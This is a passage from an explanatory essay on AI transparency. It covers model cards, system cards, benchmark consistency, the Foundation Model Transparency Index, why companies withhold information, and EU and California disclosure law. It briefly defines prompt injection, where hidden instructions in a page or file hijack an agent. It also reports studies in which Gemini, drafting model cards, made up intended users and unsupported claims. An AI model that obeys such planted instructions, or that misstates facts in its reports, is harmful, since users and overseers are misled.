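They illustrate the framework with a thought experiment similar to the hospital case. A model estimates whether a patient with heart failure will be readmitted within 30 days, and the explanation has to help a clinician act. They choose SHAP because it can explain a single prediction and they judge it affordable for the hospital. The result is a bar chart with a recent emergency admission at the top, followed by low sodium and high blood pressure, and perhaps a sentence stating the reasons.

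This design has much the same flaw as the hospital team's first draft. Its most prominent item describes something that has already happened and doesn't suggest what to do next. The sentence also gives "multiple prior readmissions" as the third reason, while the chart gives high blood pressure. That is only a slip in an illustration, but a clinician trying the design might well have noticed it. The hospital team found its own mistake because it had a list of what clinicians wanted to achieve.

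Dhar and colleagues ask who gets left out, which the question-driven process can overlook. They point out that designing for the clinician excludes the patient. The hospital team interviewed no patients. Dhar and colleagues also warn that a chart of risk factors can hide inequality, for example if past hospital stays partly reflect a patient's income. Their own table of groups is cruder, rating patients' knowledge of the subject as "low". Suresh and colleagues had criticised this kind of ranking four years earlier.

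The two approaches combine fairly easily. A team could use "who" to decide whom to interview, including people who will never use the product, and then decide what to show based on the interviewees' questions.

### Failures that nobody thinks to ask about

The main objection to relying on questions is that people can't ask about failures they don't know exist. A programmer in March 2026 had no reason to ask whether Claude Code would keep losing its earlier reasoning after an hour's break.

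Some evidence suggests that people with less experience of AI ask less about it. The hospital participants each came up with 3 to 12 questions, and their experience with AI affected the number and range of those questions. In the study of 23 practitioners, five of the six with little experience of designing for AI skipped the step of examining several examples of the model's output, compared with two of the other 17. Yet three of those six felt that they understood the model well, compared with two of the 17. This last difference rests on only five people, and one at least as large in that direction would arise by chance about one time in eleven.

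One reply is that people can ask a question that would uncover a fault they don't know about. Four of the hospital participants asked about the tool's performance, mostly its limits, and five asked about its training data without being prompted. Someone who knows nothing about the tool's mistakes can usefully ask, "What kind of mistakes does it make?" But the question helps only if the builder answers it, and the hospital team gave a confidence level instead.

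The question bank can also serve as a checklist, which Liao and colleagues recommend when a team can interview only a few users. Using it makes a team less likely to forget a whole category of questions. But the bank combines questions that existing techniques could answer with questions that designers remembered, so it will miss anything that neither source covered. In a second trial of the process, on a tool for analysing crime, users had to configure their own models and asked types of question that weren't in the bank. Chatbots and agents probably need additions too. Someone who hands a task to an agent may want to know what it remembers and what it will do without asking, and a list designed around single predictions doesn't obviously cover either.

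Builders can also tell people about failures before asking for their questions. The 23 practitioners received a list of possible harms late in the task, and seven used it to think of harms specific to their own designs. One read that the model did worse on less structured articles and realised that the most structured articles on the site might be clickbait, in which case the feature would summarise clickbait better than other articles.

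A list like that can only include failures that somebody has already found. Interviewing users or talking frankly with Anthropic's engineers before release would not have revealed the idle-session bug.

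## Documents that describe a model and its limits

Builders usually record the failures they know about in a document they publish with the model. Most of these documents follow one of four formats, which researchers and companies introduced between 2018 and 2022.

### Four formats

Electronic components come with datasheets that list the conditions under which they work. Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 that datasets, the collections of text, images or records from which models learn, should have them too. In a *datasheet for datasets*, the dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they gathered, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, how others can get it, and who will maintain it. The main readers are engineers deciding whether to train a model on the data. Gebru and colleagues also hoped that answering these questions would make creators think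 harder about their choices, so they advised against filling in datasheets automatically.

A *model card* documents one trained model, and its developer fills it in. Mitchell and colleagues introduced the format in 2019 and pictured a record of a page or two. Researchers still treat their template as the standard, among them Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*. It has nine sections:

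- Model details: who made the model and when, its version, type and licence
- Intended use: the uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid
- Factors: the groups of people, equipment or conditions that might affect how well it works
- Metrics: how the developer measured performance, and the cut-off at which a score becomes a decision
- Evaluation data: what the developer tested it on, and why
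- Training data: what it learned from
- Quantitative analyses: results for each factor, and for combinations of factors
- Ethical considerations
- Caveats and recommendations

Mitchell and colleagues had a wide readership in mind, from other developers to policymakers and people affected by the model.

Customers often buy an AI service that combines several models, and a card for each model would not show how the whole service performs. Arnold and colleagues at IBM designed the *FactSheet* for such services, basing it on manufacturers' declarations that a product meets a standard. The supplier describes the service's purpose, performance, safety and security, and where its data and models came from. A bank buying a service to transcribe phone calls could read the FactSheet before signing the contract.

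*System cards* cover the model and the system around it, including filters and other safeguards. Meta and OpenAI were publishing them by 2022. The company that makes the system writes the card, often with results from outside testers, and there is no fixed template. Researchers, regulators, journalists and business customers all use these cards, but few end-users do. Most of the end-users in Smith and colleagues' survey had never heard of them.

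### What one average leaves out

The model card's most useful idea may be the reporting of results by group. Suppose that a hospital tests a tool for predicting which patients are at risk, and that it is right about 900 out of 1,000 patients. The card could give its accuracy as 90%, or it could break the result down:

| Patients | Number | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 800 | 752 | 48 | 94% |
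| Rural | 200 | 148 | 52 | 74% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

About one in four predictions for rural patients is wrong, but a nurse who knew only the 90% accuracy figure would expect one in ten for everybody. Rural patients make up a fifth of the test patients but account for more than half of the errors, and their error rate is over four times that of city patients.

The average also depends on who was in the test. At a country hospital where 80% of patients are rural, the same tool would be correct about 78% of the time. A manager there can work this out from the table but not from the 90% average alone.

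Breaking the results down by one characteristic may not be enough. If half of the 200 rural patients were over 75, the 74% could consist of 90 correct predictions out of 100 for the younger patients and 58 out of 100 for the older ones. Mitchell and colleagues call results for combinations of characteristics, such as living in a rural area and being over 75, *intersectional*. In their example, a model that detects smiles in photographs wrongly classed older men as smiling much more often than it did other groups.

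Smaller groups give less certain results, though. With 200 patients, the margin of error around 74% is about 6 percentage points either way, and with 100 patients, the margin around 58% is about 10. This is a reason to test more people from small groups and to print the margins so that readers can allow for them. The breakdown is still worth including, because readers can't work out each group's result from the overall figure.

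### What cards contain in practice

Most research on model cards covers Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share a model. Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 of its cards in 2024. Developers had filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often.

A year later, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found a similar pattern in a much smaller sample of 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, the computing power it needs and the measures used to evaluate it. About 65% mentioned safety tests, and about 60% mentioned bias and uses to avoid, but often only superficially. The two studies chose and scored their cards differently, so comparing them can't show whether cards improved in between.

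Even when a model card contains the information, readers may struggle to find it. The 100 cards used 947 different section names, and information on how to use the model appeared under 97 of them. Someone comparing models can't rely on finding it under the same heading in each card.

Mamirov and colleagues attribute the gaps to the fact that documentation is mostly voluntary, takes time and cooperation between teams, and can reveal secrets to competitors. They also note that developers rarely update the document after a major change to the model. An out-of-date card may be worse than none if readers assume its test results apply to the current version.

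The best-documented models have gaps as well. Toma and colleagues started with the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face and selected 48 model cards with at least 1,000 words of description, no more than one from each organisation. All 48 described an intended use, but 19 listed no uses to avoid, 13 did not discuss ethical considerations, and 44 gave no results for combinations of groups, such as older people in rural areas.

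*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the latest study, found somewhat better coverage of limits, but on weak evidence. It compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face. The median card length was 451 or 483 words for popular models, depending on whether the researchers measured popularity by downloads or likes, and 230 to 240 words for unpopular ones. The researchers then searched a sample of 18 popular models' cards for keywords and found text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12.

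With only 18 cards, the true share among popular models could be from about 45% to 85%. The 12 out of 18 is probably too high, because the sampled cards were unusually long, with a median of about 1,040 words. A keyword search also doesn't distinguish useful warnings from empty ones, and it would count a card that describes an intended use but no risks. By contrast, 17 of the 18 cards included code for trying the model. Developers seem to write mainly for other developers, which makes sense on a site like Hugging Face but doesn't help other readers.

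Models with longer cards may be popular for other reasons. Large companies can afford both good documentation and good models, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that longer cards make models popular. Download counts also include downloads by programs, and people can download a model without reading its card.

### When one model does almost everything

Model cards suit models that do one task. For a smile detector, each photograph has a clear right answer, there are a limited number of groups to compare, and a score above a set cut-off counts as a smile. A chatbot, however, is intended for nearly anything people do with text. Its accuracy can vary with the user's language, the topic, the length of a document and the wording of a request, and nobody can test every combination.

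Some parts of the template do not apply to some models. Of the 48 detailed cards, 45 gave no cut-off for decisions, but many popular models generate text or images and have no such cut-off to report.

Companies have responded by adding more and more tests, but not all the same ones. In late 2025, Mamirov and colleagues compared documents from five leading developers. xAI's focused on the requests its model refuses and attempts to get around those refusals. Meta's gave a lot of space to environmental impact, and OpenAI's gave a lot to safety tests, including attacks by outside experts. Anthropic's included research on the inner workings of its model and an assessment of the model's welfare. All of this is worth knowing, but the differences make the models hard to compare.

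The cards have also become very long. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the card Anthropic published for those models in June 2026 was 319 pages long, and that the commentator, who regularly reviews such cards, skipped parts of it. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* counts more than 200 pages in the September card for their successors. Anthropic corrected the June card two days after publishing it. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes a wrong setting for one test and figures in three sections, including section 8.17.9, that named Mythos instead of Fable.

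The current card in the series, from November 2026, covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) follows the card's numbered sections. The first describes how Anthropic trained the model. The second covers severe risks, such as help with biological weapons and a model acting on its own, and includes findings from the outside evaluator METR. The next sections cover cyberattacks, safeguards against harmful requests, and the safety of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. The card also has a welfare assessment.

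An ordinary user can learn a few things from a card like this. The executive summary of the September card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), explains in fairly plain words that Fable and Mythos are one model with different levels of safeguards. The November card's section on agents covers *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an agent that reads it. Those results matter to anyone who lets Claude go through their email. But a tenant who wants to know how far to trust Claude's summary of a lease won't find a section on leases, and can't easily tell which of the many test results is most relevant.

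Most people would do better with the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. They can learn from it that Anthropic recommends a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, for most everyday work, and that if the safeguards flag a question about biology or cybersecurity, an older and less capable model will often answer it instead. Knowing this could help a biology student who gets a strangely weak answer. However, the page has no section on the kinds of mistakes the model makes. It has a table of scores on tests with names like "FrontierSWE v2", and it refers readers to the system card for details of how Anthropic ran the tests.

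The card's length is defensible because outside experts need the detail to check a company's conclusions about dangerous abilities. But the card can't also serve as a user's guide, and a shorter page written mainly to present the product doesn't serve as one either.

### High scores and unreliable answers

The scores in a card can mislead even a reader who understands every test. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The same model failed about one try in 15 on a set of questions that most people can answer in about a minute.

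*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions from researchers at Google. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that have, for example, different names or a different layout.

Benchmark results usually give the share of questions that a model gets right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also tested whether a model gets the same kind of question right every time. They ran each question six times and used the results to calculate how likely the model was to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The last column of the table gives the same figure for families that mainly test vision, such as counting objects or reading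 a chart.

| Model | Right on one try | Right 16 times out of 16 | Right 16 out of 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 4.1% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than 7 points apart on one try, but over 29 points apart when every answer has to be right. A shop that counts its stock from photographs every evening would care much more about the second difference. It would also need the vision scores, since all five models did worse on vision than overall. For a general-purpose model, a breakdown by type of task can matter as much as one by group of people.

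Part of the drop between the first two columns occurs because being right 16 times is harder than being right once. A model with an independent 99% chance of being right on each try would get all 16 right only about 85% of the time. At 97%, roughly the single-try average of the five best models, it would do so 61% of the time. Those five did better, averaging 85.8%, because their errors were concentrated on certain questions.

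Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in the same family, so users may struggle to learn which questions to avoid. For the 12 best models, in most families with any failure, the model got only one question wrong and answered the other three correctly on all six runs. A shopkeeper who tests the system on three photographs and gets three correct counts may still get a wrong count on the fourth.

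The exam makes models look less reliable on easy questions than they are in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during the exam's development. People also get some of the questions wrong. Individual testers, without a calculator or other tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try, which is lower than the best models' score on the whole exam. The testers did not answer each question 16 times, so there is no human figure for consistency. Still, the exam shows that two models with similar headline scores can differ greatly in how consistently they give users the right answer, and a model card that reports only single-try accuracy will not show this difference.

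### Letting language models write the cards

Since so many cards are missing or incomplete, some researchers have tried having language models write them. Toma and colleagues removed the existing cards from the 48 models they studied, then gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each model's remaining files and any research paper about it. Gemini had to fill in every section of the template, cite a source for each piece of information, and flag where it had too little information.

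A jury of language models then checked the new cards against the files. It found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards and one to three faulty sections in each of the other 22. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. Another 23% were plausible but unsupported claims. In one case, Gemini inferred which language a model specialised in from the model's name.

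These results may overstate the cards' accuracy. A section counted as wrong only if two jurors agreed, and one of the two main jurors was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written the cards. The researchers looked at the errors the jury reported but did not check for ones it had missed.

They did check by hand in a simpler test, in which an earlier Gemini model only had to rearrange the 48 existing cards under standard headings. It kept a median of 94% of the information. But in 15 cards it made up details about the intended users, typically adding groups such as businesses and educators that the developer had never mentioned. It also tended to drop practical tips, for example that adding a comma makes a speech model pause. Those tips are among the most useful parts of a card for an end-user, who might also be misled by the made-up details about intended users.

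A documentation tool can only draw on what somebody has already written down. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had three language models draft cards for 2,541 models and datasets. The drafts agreed closely on ethical considerations, mostly because the sources contained so little about them. Language models that filled in more of the card tended to stick less closely to the evidence. In a quality check, two experts and three language models scored 100 of the cards, and editing by another model raised most of the scores.

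Both teams tested the cards for accuracy and completeness, but neither gave them to people who had to choose or use a model. A card can be accurate and complete and still not help those people. Automation also removes the benefit Gebru and colleagues hoped for, since a developer who generates a card doesn't have to think about who might be harmed. The best use for these tools may be to draft the factual sections, with the developer writing about intended users and limits.

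### Cards for different readers

Crisan and colleagues (2022) tried to make model cards more useful with *interactive model cards*, which let readers explore the documentation and try the model on their own examples. The designers in Liao and colleagues' study wanted something similar when they found a supplier's documentation too general for their product. Crisan and colleagues first consulted experts, then watched analysts who used models at work but had no training in machine learning. In total, 30 people thought aloud while they went through standard or interactive cards.

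The researchers concluded that careful design and interactivity help non-experts orient themselves, and that wording, visual cues and warnings also matter. Zhang and colleagues cite the study as showing that interactive cards better support users' understanding. This somewhat overstates the findings, because the study collected people's comments and reactions but did not measure their understanding. It also predates ChatGPT. People can try a chatbot without a card, so an interactive card for one would need to direct them to cases where the chatbot is likely to fail.

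The most ambitious recent attempt, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, deals only with test results. It is a website that brings together about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For each result, it displays four kinds of information:

- whether the report includes the settings that someone would need to repeat the test
- how fully the test's makers have documented it
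- whether the score comes from the model's developer or from someone else
- whether scores from different sources are comparable

Readers can view the same record in two modes. The default summary mode is for regulators and other non-technical readers. It explains in plain language what a test measures, its main caveat and who it is for. If the settings are missing, it shows the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Researchers can switch to a mode that lists which settings are missing and how the set-ups differ.

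The site also shows that 96.5% of reported results were missing at least one basic setting, and that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-test pairs. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the site's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. A buyer who compares two models using scores from different companies could easily mistake such a discrepancy for a real difference between the models.

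The documentation figure needs more caution. Reuel and colleagues report that the median test had 10.7% of the information they looked for. But they took the test descriptions from another project's database, which had matching records for 211 of the 635 tests. For the other two-thirds, the site would show a gap even if the test's makers had described it thoroughly elsewhere. A regulator who sees "not documented" could wrongly conclude that a company had hidden something.

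To find out what readers need, the researchers interviewed 12 technical evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. The policy specialists said they have little time to piece together technical details, so the site has a summary mode. Feedback on the site was mostly positive, and one policy specialist called the time it saved "huge". However, all 12 worked with AI professionally, and a summary that saves time may still lead readers to the wrong conclusion. Reuel and colleagues plan a systematic test of the site's usability. A good test would give people two models with misleadingly similar scores and check whether those who read the summary choose better than those who see only the numbers.

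## What companies disclose, what they withhold and what the law requires

Companies decide most of what goes into a model card or system card, and they leave out many of the facts that outsiders ask about. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023, is the main attempt to count what is missing. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that can serve as the basis for many products.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators.

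### How the index works

Each indicator is a question with a written standard for a good enough answer, and a company gets one point for meeting that standard. One question is how users learn that the company trains its models on their data. Others are whether the model has a change log and whether the company has published the system prompt of at least one product.

The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven of them filled in a report on their flagship model. For six more, including Anthropic and xAI, the team searched public documents and wrote the report itself. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores. Each company could then object or disclose more, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

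The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Companies were least open about how they make their models:

| Part of the index | Indicators | Average points | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes into the model, such as data, labour and computing power | 34 | 9.2 | 27% |
| The model, its tests and its release | 30 | 13.8 | 46% |
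| What happens after release | 36 | 17.8 | 49% |

Companies disclosed least about training data, the computing power used in training, how people use the models, and the economic effects of that use. Midjourney and Mistral got no points in the first part of the index, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI got at most 3 out of 34. No company adequately explained how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. This affects anyone who relies on published scores, because a model that has already seen the test questions will look better than it is.

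The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Stanford CRFM's website *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that such companies got around five times as many points as the rest for the first part of the index. This is probably because a bank can refuse to sign a contract until it gets answers, which someone with a chatbot subscription can't do. Letting people download a model doesn't guarantee openness about how it was made. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all offer downloadable models, and they averaged only 30.

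For the six reports that the researchers wrote themselves, they also had an AI agent search for the same information. For each company, the agent found more than the researchers on an average of 13 indicators and less on 8. Most of the extra information was about what happens after release, which companies tend to describe in scattered places. The researchers still had to discard irrelevant results from the agent. Specialists can spend weeks looking and still miss public information, so an ordinary customer has little chance of finding it.

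The index measures disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't show that anyone understands IBM's model. Even a disclosure that sounds useful to end-users may not help them much. For example, programmers couldn't have learned about Claude Code's idle-session bug from a change log for the model, because the bug was in the application.

### Whether companies have become more secretive

The average score in 2024 was 58, so it fell by 17 points in a year. Wan and colleagues describe this as a deterioration in transparency, but they also changed what they were measuring. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new and only 9 are the same as before. Some indicators became stricter. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model does, such as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier. Questions that used to cover every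 data source now cover only the five largest.

The set of companies also changed. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney were new in 2025 and scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. The other nine companies averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the drop.

A third change was in who wrote the reports. In 2024, every company in the index wrote its own, and companies used them to publish information for the first time on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Anthropic and Mistral did not submit reports in 2025, and Mistral's score fell by 37 points. Meta did submit one, so its 29-point drop must have another cause, possibly the new indicators.

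There is some direct evidence that companies are disclosing less. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 and withheld all three in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to write a report also fell from 74% to 30%. But IBM and Writer scored considerably higher under the new indicators. Companies are clearly cooperating less with the index, but its scores can't measure how much less they are telling the public.

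### What the public learns after release

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies, focused on what happens once people are using a model. Its staff reviewed more than 150 documents on 13 organisations for the *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) and rated progress on sharing four kinds of information: how people use the models, research on effects on society, incidents and policy violations, and user feedback.

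Leading organisations had made "significant" progress on the first and "moderate" progress on the other three. Other organisations had made only limited progress on reporting incidents. The report is inconsistent on how well they share usage information, with "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. Usage was among the most opaque topics in the 2025 index, so the best companies may have improved on this since then.

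The public now has more information than ever about what people use AI for and how it might affect jobs, but it still can't find out how common serious harms are. Companies report child sexual abuse material, but the extent of most other misuse remains unknown. According to *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026), Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes specific cases, including a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Such cases show what kinds of misuse are possible, but readers can't tell from them how common that misuse is.

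### Why companies hold information back

*AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, surveyed 52 builders and interviewed seven more. The builders' main reasons for working on transparency were to find faults in their models and make them more accurate. Complying with the law and preparing for audits came last. One interviewee said that management put business first and would enforce transparency only if it became mandatory.

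Only 19 people finished the whole survey, and the study predates most of today's products and laws. But the participants all worked on transparency already, so other builders were probably even less interested in it. The participants' answers help explain why so much documentation suits engineers. Teams already produce the information that helps them fix a model, but explaining the model to the people it affects is extra work that somebody has to approve and pay for.

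As late as 2025, one company told the index's researchers that its team was too busy to write a report. Another considered this sort of transparency inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, even though such companies took the top three places in the index.

Legal risk gives companies a stronger motive to withhold information, particularly about training data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and a company that lists its sources in detail may give the next claimant evidence. Disclosure can also help competitors. A developer that spent heavily to find out which mixture of data works best would give rivals the result by publishing it, and would have less reason to pay for such research again.

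Security is probably the best argument for secrecy, because a company can't choose who reads a public document. A builder in the Mozilla study who worked on fraud detection pointed out that telling customers why the system blocked a payment would also teach fraudsters how it works. Another worried about helping people write malware that escapes detection. The same applies to the filters that stop a chatbot from helping with an attack. Most users lose little from this secrecy, since they couldn't tell from a list of data sources or a filter's design whether an answer is right.

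These arguments don't justify everything that companies withhold. It is hard to see how an attacker could exploit the amount of water used in training, or how a rival could profit from knowing how often a company enforces its own rules. IBM disclosed six things that no other company did and remains in business, although it isn't competing to build the most capable model and so may have less to lose.

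Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, makes a similar case for publishing how much computing power went into each model. Companies already know the figure, and their leaders say they favour openness. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company wanted "to really overcommunicate and be extremely transparent". Publishing the figure would give rivals a hint about how efficient a company is, but that is a small drawback given that researchers and governments could use it to follow the technology.

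The case for secrecy is therefore strong for methods of detecting abuse, fairly strong for the details of training data, and weak for known faults, changes to a product, and what a company does with people's conversations. End-users in Smith and colleagues' survey cared most about accuracy and personal data, so the case for withholding much of what they want to know is weak.

### What the law requires

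The European Union's AI Act places different duties on *providers*, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and *deployers*, organisations that use them in their work. The duties apply in stages, and amendments in July 2026 postponed some of them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

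| Duty | Who receives the information | Applies from | Will an end-user or affected person see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Users | August 2, 2026 | Yes |
| EU: label deepfakes and some AI-written text on public matters | The audience | August 2, 2026 | Yes |
| EU: put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated content | Detection software | August 2, 2026 (December 2, 2026 for systems already on sale) | Only with a tool that reads the mark |
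| EU: supply instructions for use with a high-risk system | Deployers | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | Only if the deployer passes them on |
| EU: tell people that a listed high-risk system is helping to decide about them | Affected people | December 2, 2027 | Yes |
| EU: document a general-purpose model | Regulators, and companies that build on the model | August 2, 2025, for new models | No |
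| EU: publish a summary of training content | Anyone | August 2, 2025, for new models | Only if they look for it |
| California: publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Anyone | January 1, 2026 | Only if they look for it |
| California: report critical safety incidents | State officials | January 1, 2026 | No |

The first three duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act. Deployers must also tell people when they are exposed to a system that recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric features, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The duty to label text on public matters doesn't apply if someone has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Providers don't have to tell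 users they are dealing with AI if this is obvious, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* describes that exception as limited.

Article 50 mostly helps people who might mistake a machine for a person or a fake video for a real one. The chatbot notice it requires doesn't cover job applicants whose CVs go through sorting software, because they never interact with the software.

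The applicant has to rely on the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives tools for hiring and credit scoring as examples. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but for the uses listed in the Act they will now apply from December 2, 2027, as Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms in its guide *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Even then, the duty to tell people will cover only the listed uses, so a patient whose doctor relies on an AI medical device will get no notice under it, even if the device counts as high-risk.

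The instructions for use in Article 13 could be the most informative document the law requires. They have to cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could make it risky, and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. They also have to help deployers interpret the output. An employer might learn from them that a hiring tool works less well for applicants with foreign qualifications. The Act doesn't entitle those applicants to read the instructions, though it includes a separate right to an explanation of some decisions.

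The amendments also reduce some public disclosure. A provider that concludes a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk is exempt from the main duties but must register the system in an EU database. The European Union has shortened the required entry, while describing registration as crucial for public accountability. National authorities can still ask for the provider's reasoning, but journalists and campaigners will have less information.

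Regulators get the fullest documentation on general-purpose models, on request. It includes the computing power used in training, the figure Ritchie wants companies to publish. Companies that build products on a model get a separate set of documents about its abilities and limits. The public gets a summary of the training content.

California's law requires developers to publish more. Before or when a developer releases a new model, it must publish the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. The largest developers must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They may remove details to protect trade secrets or security. These disclosures help specialists check a company's safety work but contain little about everyday mistakes.

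Of these duties, the ones most likely to inform ordinary people essentially require only a notice that AI is involved. None of them would have required Anthropic to tell programmers about the idle-session bug.

### Seeing a system without being able to change it

A stricter law would not necessarily solve the problem. In *Seeing Without Knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue that people who call for transparency often assume that seeing inside a system lets people learn how it works and then hold someone responsible for it, though either step can fail.

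Disclosing information may not help people understand a system, because a page of code or a table of test scores means nothing to most people. Even an expert can struggle to understand a system that keeps changing, or one whose results depend on how staff use it. An organisation can also hide an important document, intentionally or not, by releasing a huge number of others with it.

Understanding a decision does not give people the power to change it. A claimant may know why an automated system stopped a benefit and still have nobody to appeal to. Ananny and Crawford object that the ideal of transparency leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it. If those individuals fail, the company can say that it told them. Ananny and Crawford want people to examine the whole system, including its staff, rules, data and institutions as well as its software, and ask who can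 change it.

Most end-users in Smith and colleagues' survey had never heard of model cards. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that more people wanted laws and an appeals procedure than wanted information about a decision.

Defenders of disclosure usually reply that it doesn't depend on everybody reading it. Few people read company accounts, but investors and reporters do, which makes it harder for the company to lie to everyone else. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky assign a similar role in AI to campaigners, academics and journalists, who dig out information and explain it to the people affected. Anthropic's report on Claude Code reached some users this way, through InfoQ's article and Willison's comments.

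The transparency index is probably the best example. Companies published new information for its second edition, and Wan and colleagues, who are judging their own influence, report that the first edition contributed to the EU's rules on general-purpose models. But the index also shows the weakness of the reply, because 16 of the 23 companies declined to write a report the following year and the researchers couldn't compel them.

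Regulators can compel companies to disclose information, but they often receive it in confidence. Partnership on AI warns that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour confidential disclosure. Confidentiality may be right for unfixed security flaws, but for most other information it means the public has to trust that the regulator is competent and willing to act.

So the reply works best when an expert can obtain the information and somebody has the power to act on it. It works less well for someone who has to decide now. A journalist can expose a pattern of bad legal advice from a chatbot, but can't tell a tenant whether the chatbot's summary of their lease is correct.

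### Choosing the reader first

Laws and indexes mostly specify what a company must publish, and standards can go further by specifying what a product should offer its users. IEEE, an international professional body for engineers, tried this in 2022 with a standard called IEEE 7001. It sets six levels of transparency for users:

- Level 0 offers little or no transparency.
- Level 1 gives users accessible information about how the system works, with example scenarios.
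- Level 2 adds interactive training material.
- Level 3 lets users get a short, immediate explanation of what the system has just done.
- Level 4 lets them get one for what it does in a given situation.
- Level 5 explains the system's behaviour continuously and adapts to the user's needs and circumstances.

In *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) examined whether a late draft of the standard made sense to the people who would apply it. In late 2021, they ran an online questionnaire and then interviewed designers, a group they defined to include developers and people who buy or operate systems. Participants thought transparency was important but difficult to achieve, and they welcomed help. However, many did not find the standard's recommendations particularly appropriate.

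A higher level on the scale isn't always better. A running commentary could be a nuisance in a spelling checker, and Schor and colleagues cite earlier research in which too much information reduced people's trust. The levels also describe how a product delivers an explanation more than what users need to learn from it. A chatbot can explain itself at any moment in fluent, personal language, which looks a lot like level 5. The standard defines transparency as truthful and meaningful to the person receiving it, but checking that a product has an explanation button is much easier than checking that the explanation meets this definition.

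Allison-Hope and Wallace want a company to identify who will read a report, and what those readers have to decide, before it chooses the contents. They borrow a test from financial reporting, where information is *material* if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the main readers' decisions. Benchmark results may be material to a customer choosing a model, but they are unlikely to mean much to an investor. Allison-Hope and Wallace also want companies to report regularly and in a consistent format, so that readers can compare them.

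Wallace and Allison-Hope both have a stake in the idea. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted recommendations on corporate disclosure, and Allison-Hope counts it as a client. Much of their work concerns investors, and they treat information for individual users as a separate matter.

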